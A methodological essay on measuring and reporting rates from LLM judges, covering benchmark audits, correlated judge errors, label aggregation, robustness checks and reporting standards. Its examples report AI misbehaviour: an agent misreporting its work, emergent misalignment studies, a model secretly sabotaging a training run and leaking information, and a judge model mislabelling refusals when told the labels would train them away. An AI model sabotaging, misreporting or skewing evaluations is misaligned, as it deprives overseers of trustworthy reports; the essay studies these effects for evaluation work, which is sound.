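The physicians' 50 blinded recomputations are better evidence. Their scores matched Gemini's new answers in 37 cases and the original answers in 10. If these 50 cases are typical of the 286 disputed answers, about 229 of the original answers are wrong, or 21.9% of the benchmark. They may not be typical, because the researchers drew them from the cases with the largest disagreements. Nobody checked the answers that Gemini had confirmed, and the physicians' comparison allowed a difference of one point on small whole-number scores. The audit establishes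 that the benchmark has many errors and that most of Gemini's disputed corrections are improvements, but it does not give a precise error rate.

Ye and colleagues also estimated the average relative error across the whole test set. They deliberately favoured the original answers by assuming that every answer outside the disputed group was perfect. The original answers still had an error of about 19.8%, compared with at most 9.3% for the new ones. This calculation assumes that old and new answers nearly match on all 761 undisputed questions, but 160 of those have no agreed new answer. If those 160 are excluded, the same method still gives the new answers a lower error on the remaining 887 questions, at about 10% compared with 23%.

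Grading four current models against the corrected reference answers raised their accuracy by 16 to 23 points. Some of that gain could be spurious, because any mistake they share with Gemini would count as correct.

### Agreement between models

Research teams often support a judged rate by showing that a second model agrees with the first. In *SciIntBench*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 agreed on 96.3% of responses, but each agreed less often with the majority of three human annotators. By the formula for shared errors, both judges were wrong on about 7% of responses. Their average error rate was about 9%, while the lower bound from their disagreements alone was 1.9%.

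The benchmark asks models for help with research misconduct, using wording that ranges from blatant to disguised. The human audit covered 1,000 responses, 200 for each of the five kinds of prompt. The judges matched the human majority less often on the "Covert" prompts, which use ordinary research language, than they did overall. On these prompts, the judges agreed with each other 92.4% of the time but with the human majority only about 77% of the time.

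| Covert prompts | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 differs from the human majority | 22.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 differs from the human majority | 23.4% |
| The two judges differ from each other | 7.6% |
| Both judges differ from the human majority (calculated) | about 19% |

More than 80% of each judge's errors on these prompts were therefore also made by the other judge. If their errors had been independent, the two would have agreed only about 65% of the time. The calculation is approximate because it combines an audit of 197 responses with agreement on about 4,000, but the gap between observed and expected agreement is far too large to be sampling error. The judges' errors were evidently not independent, even though the models come from competing companies.

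The 96.3% agreement figure also excludes 1,052 of the 21,600 responses because at least one judge returned no usable verdict. Claude failed to return one for 7.0% of responses to the most disguised prompts and about 3% of responses to the more open prompts. If the missing responses are harder to judge, the true agreement is lower.

#### Adding more judges

A larger panel helps less than its size suggests. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, had 32 models label language-inference questions, such as whether one sentence follows from another. Many people had already labeled each question. The models' errors coincided so often that the panel was worth only about two independent votes on each of three datasets. In the formula for repeated verdicts, this corresponds to a correlation of almost 0.5 between judges.

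The study also measured how well the panel reproduced the spread of human opinion by comparing the share of judges choosing each label with the share of people choosing it. The panel matched the human shares as closely as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would, depending on the dataset. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of similar judges raised this only to between 2.4 and 4.0 people.

A panel can have a low human equivalent even when it always picks the label most people choose. Suppose 60% of people choose one label, 30% another and 10% a third, and all 32 judges choose the most popular one. The panel's squared error is $0.4^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.26$. One randomly chosen person has an expected squared error of $1 - (0.6^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2) = 0.54$, and averaging $m$ people divides this by $m$. The panel's error therefore matches that of $0.54/0.26 \approx 2.1$ people. The low numbers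 are evidence that the panel is a poor substitute for a survey of human opinion, but not that its majority verdict is usually wrong.

Replacing some of a panel's judges can help more than adding judges. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced up to two with less accurate ones whose errors overlapped less with the others'. The panel's accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points, and the diversity of its errors rose by 25% to 56%. Finding such replacements requires human labels, so the judges' verdicts alone are not enough to select a panel that can serve as an independent check.

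#### Confident errors

A judge's most confident errors are the hardest to catch, because nobody has an obvious reason to check them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that other models usually miss them too. It studied Jev and a similar judge called the Decider, whose errors might differ from those of ordinary LLM judges because they write out no reasoning. Three LLM judges from different companies gave the same wrong verdict in 96.0% of their judgments on Jev's most confident errors, compared with 50.3% if the errors had been independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

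Majority voting could not have corrected many of these errors. To outvote one of Jev's errors, at least two of the three LLM judges must give a different verdict. Only 4% of their verdicts differed, so if all three judged every case, a majority vote could have corrected at most 6% of the errors. For the Decider, the limit is about 20%. More expensive models from the same companies also repeated the errors.

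Some of these "errors" may not be mistakes by the judges. When several models confidently contradict a human label, the label is sometimes wrong, and selecting confident errors will pick up such cases. On the seven datasets with graded scales, the human raters had followed each dataset's original instructions, whereas the judges used rubrics that the researchers had written. The judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels on all seven, which could be due to shared mistakes or to rubrics that describe a slightly different standard.

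Agreement between models helps find random mistakes and decide which outputs people should read first. It is weak evidence that a rate is right unless human labels have shown how often the judges are wrong on the same outputs.

### When the reference itself is contested

An audit usually treats the human labels as correct, although annotators also disagree with each other. On the Covert prompts in *SciIntBench*, all three annotators gave the same label to 77.2% of responses, which implies that pairs of annotators agreed about 85% of the time on average. The judges matched the majority label only about 77% of the time, so human disagreement explains part of their poor result but probably not all of it.

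Sometimes the disagreement comes from an incomplete question. Many MedCalc-Bench notes describe a patient over several weeks, and the question doesn't say whether the score should reflect admission, the worst day or discharge. Guidelines also change. To compare opioid doses, doctors convert them to an equivalent dose of morphine. For 70 mg of methadone a day, the equivalent is 840 mg under older US guidance, which uses a factor of 12, and 329 mg under current guidance, which uses 4.7. Some states still appear to use the older rule. Asking more physicians would not settle which answer is correct, because the question needs to specify the guideline.

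A small relabelling exercise shows how much definitions can matter. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (Kim, 2026) studies a system that converts table images into code and revises the code after criticism from a judge. An LLM had sorted 48 of the criticisms into four categories, such as real errors and claims that contradict the reference table. Kim relabelled them blind and agreed with the LLM on 39 (81.2%, kappa 0.65).

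The nine disagreements affected some results much more than others. Under the LLM's labels, the system acted on a claim that contradicted the reference in 16 cases, and the table got worse in 13 of them (81.2%). Under Kim's labels, there were 20 such cases and the table still got worse in 13, so the rate fell to 65.0%. Among the tables with the largest losses, 12 of 13 criticisms contradicted the reference under both sets of labels.

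Kim then divided the contradictory claims into hallucinations, which referred to things that were not in the image, and differences of convention, which described real content but followed a different formatting convention from the reference. After sharpening this distinction, Kim relabelled 24 of the 27 claims first tagged as hallucinations as differences of convention. The annotator and the claims were the same both times, so the change came from the definition, and a second annotator using the first definition might have confirmed a hallucination count that was far too high. No second annotator took part, so we don't know how others would apply the new definition.

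How auditors combine human ratings can also create apparent judge error. In one essay dataset in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, 46.8% of the average human ratings fell halfway between two levels, and the researchers rounded them up. This rounding alone raises the average label by about 0.23 levels, so a judge that matched the unrounded ratings would look too strict. On four of the six datasets with several raters, the LLM judges and Jev agreed with the combined labels more closely than a typical rater agreed with the other raters. A judge can therefore look better than an individual rater and still be systematically stricter than raters are on average.

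The rule for combining several people's yes-or-no labels can change the rate substantially. Suppose three people label all of the laboratory's transcripts, and all three see misreporting in 60, exactly two in 27, and exactly one in 75.

| Rule for a positive | Rate |
|---|---|
| All three labellers say yes | 6.0% |
| At least two say yes | 8.7% |
| Average rate of the three labellers | 10.3% |
| At least one says yes | 16.2% |

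Judge 1's 12% is too high under the majority rule and too low if one labeller's concern is enough to count a transcript. A laboratory that wants to estimate what most careful readers would conclude should use the majority, while one choosing transcripts for a safety review may prefer to include any that worried even one reader. The laboratory should choose the rule before the audit, keep each person's labels, and report how often they disagreed. If only one person labels each transcript, the audit will give about 10.3% on average but won't show that the labellers disagree on about one transcript in ten.

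## Testing and reporting a rate across judge configurations

An audit measures how well one judge configuration worked. Readers also need to know whether the conclusion depends on that configuration, because the researchers could usually have defended several others. Researchers can check this with little extra work by re-scoring the stored outputs under other configurations, provided they decide what they are testing before they see the new verdicts.

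### The procedure

1. Freeze the outputs. Keep every raw output under a fixed identifier, including refusals and crashed runs, and generate nothing new.
2. State the claim. It can be a level ("the agent misreports in more than 10% of transcripts"), a difference ("less often than the previous agent") or a ranking. If small differences don't matter, say how small.
3. Choose the configurations.
4. Re-score every output with every configuration, and run the main one twice to get its flip rate.
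5. Compare the verdicts item by item as well as in total.
6. Check whether the claim survives, under a rule written before step 4.

A configuration is defensible if the researchers could have justified it as their main one without knowing the results. The first alternative should be a judge model from another developer, since the choice of model changed more verdicts than the prompt did when Vaugrante and Hagendorff had judges grade answers. A reworded prompt is a sensible second alternative, as is a different threshold for judges that give scores. Researchers can drop a configuration that does badly on labelled outputs, but only if they set the minimum accuracy in advance, because otherwise they can too easily find fault with a judge whose result they dislike.

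The rule in step 6 should require a significant result only under the main configuration, and a difference in the same direction under all the others. Requiring significance from every judge would be too strict. If each of three judges has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the chance that all three detect it is between 51% and 80%, depending on how correlated their verdicts are.

### Levels, differences and rankings

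Suppose the laboratory's previous agent misreported in 20% of its transcripts and the new one in 8.75%, and that each judge is equally accurate on both agents.

| Claim | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Survives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new agent's rate is above 10% | 12.0% | 7.0% | no |
| The new agent misreports less often than the old one | 12.0% against 21.0% | 7.0% against 14.8% | yes |
| The rate fell by at least 8 points | 9.0 points | 7.8 points | no |

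The measured rate depends on the judge, but it falls under both. The third claim is true, since the real fall is 11.25 points, yet it fails under judge 2. The measured fall is smaller than the real one under both judges, and smaller under judge 2 than under judge 1. A claim that fails this test is therefore unsupported by the verdicts, but not necessarily false.

A ranking usually stays the same when the judge changes if the gaps between systems are much larger than the variation in those gaps from judge to judge. Rankings are therefore most likely to change on leaderboards where many systems have similar scores.

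Reporting a rate as "7% to 12%, depending on the judge" is useful, but this range is not a confidence interval. It happens to contain the true rate here, but both judges' estimates would be too high if the true rate were 1% and too low if it were 50%. Adding judge configurations never narrows the range, whereas adding data narrows a confidence interval. The range also leaves out sampling error, so each end needs its own confidence interval.

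### Comparing the two judges transcript by transcript

Judge 1 flags 120 of the laboratory's 1,000 transcripts, and judge 2 flags 70, including 60 that judge 1 also flags. The last column combines the audit's estimates with the judges' known error rates.

| Verdicts | Transcripts | Truly positive (about) |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 60 | 56 |
| Only judge 1 positive | 60 | 18 |
| Only judge 2 positive | 10 | 5 |
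| Both negative | 870 | 9 |

The judges agree on 930 transcripts, or 93%. Chance agreement is $0.12 \times 0.07 + 0.88 \times 0.93 \approx 0.827$, so Cohen's kappa is $(0.93 - 0.827)/(1 - 0.827) \approx 0.60$. Neither number shows whether the judges' rates differ by more than chance. *McNemar's test* does, and it uses only the disagreements. If $b$ transcripts are positive only for judge 1 and $c$ only for judge 2, the statistic is

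$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(60-10)^2}{70} \approx 35.7$$

If the judges flagged transcripts equally often, the disagreements would split about evenly, and the statistic would exceed 3.84 5% of the time. A value of 35.7 would come up about twice in a billion tries. Repeat noise differs because flips between two runs of the same judge split almost evenly between the two directions.

The test shows that one judge flags more than the other, but not which is closer to the truth. The last column of the table helps with that, since it shows that judge 1 finds 18 real cases that judge 2 misses but also raises 42 extra false alarms.

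The judges' known error rates explain the whole 5-point gap, because the Rogan–Gladen correction brings both reported rates to about 8.75%.

#### If the corrected rates still disagree

The first explanation to rule out for a difference between the corrected rates is chance. If the laboratory measures both judges' error rates on the same 100 positive and 200 negative transcripts, the 95% interval for the difference is about ±4.5 points. Corrected rates of 7% and 11% could therefore differ by chance alone.

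If the difference is too large to be due to chance, the most likely cause is that at least one judge's error rates differ between the calibration set and the real transcripts. The calibration cases may be easier, or a provider may have updated the model between the two rounds of scoring. Invalid verdicts may also have been handled differently for each judge, which is quick to check. Or one judge may be applying a different definition from the human labellers, which reading 20 or 30 of the disagreements will usually reveal.

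Human labels can also be wrong. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) argues that researchers treat human judgment as the gold standard without agreeing on what it consists of or how to collect it. This disagreement can make the corrected rates differ if the laboratory calibrated each judge on labels from different people or under different instructions. If both judges share one random sample of labels, a flawed definition shifts both corrected rates together, so matching rates are not evidence that the labels are right.

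### Three published checks

#### Every main comparison under three judges

In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) studied how to repair training data that causes emergent misalignment. Epifano trained a Qwen model on a mixture of bad medical advice and harmless chat, and on versions of that mixture with a quarter of the bad answers either deleted or replaced with correct ones. The main judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated 28.5% of the coherent answers as misaligned after training on the original data, 26.8% after deletion and 19.5% after correction.

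Epifano fixed the comparisons, the equivalence margins and the main judge before the experiments. A comparison counted as a difference if all three training runs agreed on its direction and $p$ was below 0.05. It counted as equivalent if it did not meet that test and its 95% interval stayed within its equivalence margin. All other comparisons were unresolved. Three judges scored ten of the 11 main comparisons and gave the same classification in eight of them. The table shows one of the eight and the two exceptions.

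| Comparison | Main judge's estimate (points) | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting against deleting | −7.3 | difference | difference | difference |
| Deleting against doing nothing | −1.7 | unresolved | difference | unresolved |
| Retraining a misaligned model on corrected answers to the original prompts, against correct answers to other prompts | −0.1 | equivalent | equivalent | difference |

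The main finding holds with all three judges. A paper that had used only GPT-4o would also have reported that deletion has a small effect, but the results from the other two judges do not settle whether it does.

The equivalence claim in the last row was lost mainly because of the rule, not the judge. Under Gemini, the difference was −0.6 points, with an interval from −1.0 to −0.1, well inside that judge's margin of ±4.7. But under the rule, a result that differs significantly from zero cannot count as equivalent, however small the difference. Standard equivalence tests check only whether the interval lies inside the margin, and by that criterion the result is equivalent under all three judges. Epifano nevertheless kept to the rule and claimed equivalence under only two.

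Epifano would also replace GPT-4o, the judge in earlier papers, with GPT-5.6 Luna only if the two judges' alignment scores correlated at 0.9 or more and each comparison in the first batch kept its sign in every training run. The correlation was 0.95, and kappa for the misaligned verdict was 0.90. Gemini's scores correlated with GPT-4o's just as well, but kappa was only 0.76 because Gemini put fewer answers below the threshold. A correlation between scores is therefore not enough to justify replacing a judge when the published figure is a rate.

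In this study too, rates varied more between judges than the differences between rates did. The share of corrected answers that failed a strict quality threshold was 0.47% with GPT-4.1 as the judge and 7.9% with GPT-5.6 Luna. The eleventh comparison, on a model trained to exploit flaws in its tasks, used only one judge, so it is unknown whether the result would hold under another.

#### A check on 100 completions

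Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, evaluated more than a million responses to test for emergent misalignment in GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained each open model on insecure code and on secure code, using two random seeds for each, and compared the average alignment scores that Claude Haiku 4.5 gave on a scale from 0 to 10. Two of the 12 showed a significant difference with both seeds.

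As a check on the judge, Haiku, GPT-4.1-mini also scored 100 representative completions. Agreement between the two models was moderate, with a kappa of 0.65 and a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.63. Haiku's repeat scores agreed almost perfectly, with an intraclass correlation of 0.98, so the remaining concern is systematic error.

The check is too small to support the claim. Its 100 completions are spread over 13 models with two kinds of training data, which leaves about four for each combination. That is too few to show whether Haiku's errors differ between the secure and insecure versions of a model, which would distort the comparison. The check also measures agreement on single completions and does not test whether the conclusions would hold with a different judge.

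DeepSeek-V3.1 would almost certainly still qualify under a different judge. Its scores differed by 3.1 points with one seed and 4.4 with the other, too much for an ordinary change of judge to remove. The count of two in 12 is less certain. Qwen3-235B qualified with differences of 1.02 and 1.21 points, while Llama-3.1-70B did not because its first difference, 0.99 points, was not significant. A slightly different judge could change either result. Each tested model version had 720 completions, so a second judge could have re-scored the final versions of these borderline models with a few thousand calls.

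#### String matching, a judge and three tolerances

In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, Pall (2026) scored the same answers from 12 models to 406 questions on Indian financial regulation, once with string matching and once with a small judge, phi4-mini. The judge's prompt allowed numbers to differ from the reference by up to 1%, and Pall repeated the scoring with a tolerance of 0.1% and with none. The table shows the accuracy of six of the 12 models.

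| Model | String matching | Judge, exact | Judge, 0.1% | Judge, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.7% | 92.9% | 92.9% | 89.7% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 83.7% | 94.3% | 93.6% | 88.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 78.8% | 87.7% | 87.7% | 87.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 76.8% | 96.8% | 95.8% | 93.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.1% | 95.6% | 95.1% | 94.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 75.1% | 95.6% | 94.6% | 92.4% |

The correlation between the string-matching and judge rankings is −0.27 at the 1% tolerance, −0.13 at 0.1% and −0.32 with exact matching. With 12 models, the 95% interval for the first figure is wide, from about −0.7 to 0.4, but it excludes the strong agreement expected from two measures of the same ability. Pall's claim that the two methods rank the models differently therefore holds at all three tolerances.

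The judge's own ranking is much less trustworthy. Any answer that passes a strict tolerance also passes a looser one, so loosening the tolerance should never lower a score. Yet 11 of the 12 models scored lower with a 1% tolerance than with exact matching, and LLaMA-3.3-70B lost almost 6 points. Evidently phi4-mini does not apply the tolerance as written, and the three tolerance settings work more like three rewordings of the prompt.

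Pall also reports that seven of the 12 models move by four or more ranks across the tolerances, but this is partly due to how the paper numbers ties. Tied models share a rank and the next model gets the next number, so last place is rank 7 in one column and rank 11 in another. Gemma 3 4B therefore counts as having moved four ranks, even though it is last at every tolerance. If ties used up places, so that two models tied at rank 3 were followed by rank 5, five models would move by four or more ranks.

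A person checked 174 answers on which phi4-mini and a second judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, disagreed. The person agreed with phi4-mini on 43.1% of them. A better judge could produce a third ranking, which might be closer to the one from string matching.

The study also shows how hard it is to write a decision rule in advance. DeepSeek-R1-Distill is last under string matching, and Pall had promised to make its rise a central finding only if the judge supported it. But Pall could use the judge in two ways. The model ties for seventh if the judge alone decides, and for first if an answer counts as correct whenever either method accepts it. Pall reported both results. A rule that names the exact formula for the score avoids this problem.

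### Separating judge effects from system effects

With several judges and several systems, comparing pairs of judges soon becomes unwieldy. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, propose fitting one regression to all the verdicts. Their worked examples mostly use scores from 1 to 10. For yes-or-no verdicts, the same idea gives

$$\log\frac{\Pr(\text{positive})}{1-\Pr(\text{positive})} = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{judge}} + \beta_{\text{system}} + \beta_{\text{judge,system}} + u_{\text{item}}$$

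The left side is the log-odds of a positive verdict. On the right, $\beta_0$ is the overall average, $\beta_{\text{judge}}$ reflects how often a judge gives positive verdicts, and $\beta_{\text{system}}$ reflects how often a system receives them. The *interaction* $\beta_{\text{judge,system}}$ is any additional effect specific to one judge and one system, such as a judge's preference for its own model family. The item term $u_{\text{item}}$ accounts for the similarity between verdicts on the same transcript. Without it, two judges' verdicts on 1,000 transcripts would count as 2,000 independent observations.

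The regression is Bayesian. It starts from a broad prior distribution for each coefficient and returns a posterior distribution. From the posterior, researchers compute a *credible interval*, a range that contains the coefficient with 95% probability if the model is right. To decide whether a term is needed, they compare how well models with and without it predict held-out data.

Human labellers can enter the regression as additional judges. The hierarchical version assumes each judge's effect comes from a distribution for its group, human or LLM, so it estimates both the average gap between the groups and the spread within each. If a judge has few verdicts, its estimated effect is pulled toward the group average. With only two or three judges in a group, the model cannot estimate the spread reliably.

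The fitted model can also explain why judges disagree. In one of the paper's simulated examples, Krippendorff's alpha between graders was below zero, meaning they agreed less than would be expected by chance. Alpha rose substantially when Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's average strictness from the predicted scores. Most of the disagreement therefore came from constant differences in strictness, which are much easier to handle than erratic scoring.

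The coefficients need careful reading, as the laboratory's old and new agents show.

| | Old agent | New agent | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 21.0% | 12.0% | 0.67 |
| Judge 2 | 14.8% | 7.0% | 0.84 |
| True rate | 20.0% | 8.75% | 0.96 |

The two judges' falls differ by 0.17, so the regression contains an interaction even though neither judge treats the agents differently. This happens because constant sensitivity and specificity do not produce a constant shift in log-odds. A small interaction is therefore weak evidence that a judge favours one agent. The system effect is also too small under both judges, and adding more judges with similar faults would not correct it. The regression can estimate how the judges differ from each other, but estimating how far they are from the truth requires human labels.

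To decide whether an effect is small enough to ignore, Dubois and colleagues suggest a *region of practical equivalence*, an interval around zero set before the analysis. A common default is ±0.18 on the log-odds scale. Around a rate of 12%, this interval covers rates from 10.2% to 14.0%, which may be too generous for a safety claim. It is better to choose the margin in percentage points and convert it to log-odds.

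All the paper's examples use simulated data, so they show that the method recovers effects the authors built in, but not how well it works on messy real verdicts. The open-source package HiBayes includes the models.

### Choosing the most favourable judge

A researcher who tries several configurations and reports only the most favourable one can find a difference between agents where none exists. Suppose two agents misreport equally often, and the configurations' errors in the measured gap are independent, with a standard deviation of 2 points. Choosing the configuration that most favours one agent will give that agent an apparent advantage of 1.7 points on average with three configurations, and 3.1 points with ten.

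Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, repeated 37 text-labelling tasks from 21 social science studies with 18 models and several prompts, then tested 2,361 hypotheses on the resulting labels. For 94.4% of the hypotheses that had no significant effect under the human labels, at least one configuration produced a significant one. Some of these may be real effects that were too small for the human labels to detect, rather than false discoveries. That would not explain why, for 68.3% of the hypotheses that did have a significant effect under the human labels, at least one configuration produced a significant effect in the opposite direction.

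These figures show what a determined researcher could do, but an honest one who picks a single reasonable configuration will also often reach a wrong conclusion. Even with the most capable models tested, about 31% of conclusions were wrong. In most of these errors, the labels failed to show a real effect. Error rates were highest, approaching 70%, for results close to the significance threshold.

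Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the configuration in advance and reporting every combination tried. Registration cannot stop researchers from experimenting first and registering the configuration that gave the best result. A claim is harder to manufacture if it has to hold under several configurations, particularly if someone else, such as the benchmark's developers, chose one of them. Researchers can legitimately choose a judge for its accuracy on human labels, as long as they do so before they see how it ranks their own system.

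### What to report

The following is enough for a reader to recompute a judged rate and test it with another judge.

| Item | Contents |
|---|---|
| Counts | planned runs, saved outputs, exclusions, positive verdicts and the denominator |
| Judge configuration | exact model version, dates of use, full prompt, settings, length limit, threshold and parser |
| Invalid verdicts | number for each judge and system, and how they were counted |
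| Rates | uncorrected and corrected, with intervals and the number of human labels |
| Range | the result under every configuration tried, including those dropped |
| Audit | how the sample was drawn, what the labellers saw, weights and disagreements |
| Released data | each output's verdicts, the judges' raw replies and the human labels |

The full prompt includes any sentence about what the verdicts are for. A summary of the rubric would leave that sentence out, yet it can change the error rate substantially. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a report on Anthropic's alignment blog, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) asked judges whether an AI had followed its operator's instructions. In all 18 transcripts the AI had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of calls when told that non-compliant examples would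 be used to train such behaviour away, and in 3.3% when told the opposite. The researchers had chosen cases that Claude models tend to care about, and judges from other companies had error rates of only 1% to 14% under the first prompt.

The same experiment shows why a report should include length limits and invalid verdicts. With a limit of 10,000 tokens, many of Opus 4.8's replies ended before they reached a label, and its measured error rate was 50.0%. Raising the limit to 32,000 tokens almost eliminated these failures and increased the measured rate to 74.4%.

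For the laboratory's new agent, a results paragraph could read as follows.

> All 1,000 planned runs produced a transcript, and both judges returned a readable verdict on each. Judge 1 flagged 120 transcripts as misreporting (12.0%, 95% interval 10.0% to 14.0%) and judge 2 flagged 70 (7.0%, 5.4% to 8.6%). They disagreed on 70 transcripts. A second run of judge 1 changed 37 verdicts and flagged 117 transcripts. On a separate set of 100 positive and 200 negative transcripts with human labels, judge 1 had a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95, and judge 2 had 0.70 and 0.99. Correcting for these error rates gives 8.8% (4.4% to 13.1%) for judge 1 and 8.7% (5.6% to 11.8%) for judge 2. Auditors who had not seen the verdicts labelled 200 of the 1,000 transcripts, including all 70 disagreements, and their reweighted estimate is 8.8% (about 8% to 13%). The planned claim that the rate exceeds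 10% holds under judge 1 but not under judge 2, and the corrected rates do not support it. No other configurations were tried. The appendix gives both complete judge configurations, and the released files contain all transcripts, verdicts, raw replies and human labels.

### Current practice

Few papers come close to this. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used LLMs to extract the evaluation methods from papers at four language-technology conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of 3,334 papers on text generation, 679 used an LLM judge, and 254 of those compared the judge's output with human judgments.

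Fewer than 8% of all 3,334 papers validated an LLM judge, but most of them didn't use one. Among the papers that did, 37.4% validated it. People sometimes misquote this result. Vaugrante and Hagendorff, for example, write that fewer than 8% of studies with an LLM judge validate it. In 2025 alone, 46% of papers used a judge and 16% validated one, so about a third of the papers that used a judge validated it.

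The corrected figure also relies on an LLM's judgments. The LLM decided whether each of the 433 papers with both a judge and a human evaluation had compared the two, and it agreed with human readers on 88.9% of a sample of 90. If it was wrong on 11% of the 433 and all the mistakes went in one direction, the true share could be as low as about 30% or as high as about 44%, depending on the direction. Even at 44%, most papers would not have validated their judge.

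Even a validated judge usually comes with only a correlation or an agreement score, which can't be used to correct a rate. In a subset of 70 papers that people read in detail, the median correlation between judges and humans was around 0.4 or lower for qualities such as fluency and coherence. Yang and colleagues also found that, of the papers that ran both human and LLM-judge evaluations without comparing them, 76.3% had measured at least one quality both ways and so already had the data for a comparison.

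The report by Lynch and colleagues is a good example of how a leading laboratory describes its graders. They estimate how often 12 or 13 models misbehave in each of several simulated workplaces, with 20 runs per model. They name the judge (GPT-5.5), define what counts as a hit, give the counts and publish every transcript. They also state that their confidence intervals cover only variation between runs, not judge errors, which many papers leave unstated. For these frequency estimates, however, they report neither the judge's error rates nor results from a second judge.

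With 20 runs per model, sampling error often matters more than judge error. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged a training run in 11 of 20 runs, and the 95% interval for that rate is 34% to 74%. Judge errors matter most for rare behaviours. In a scenario about leaking confidential information, the judge flagged nine of 260 runs, and six models had exactly one flagged run each. A 2% false-alarm rate would produce about five flags even if no model leaked anything. The transcripts are public, so anyone can read those nine to settle whether the leaks were real.
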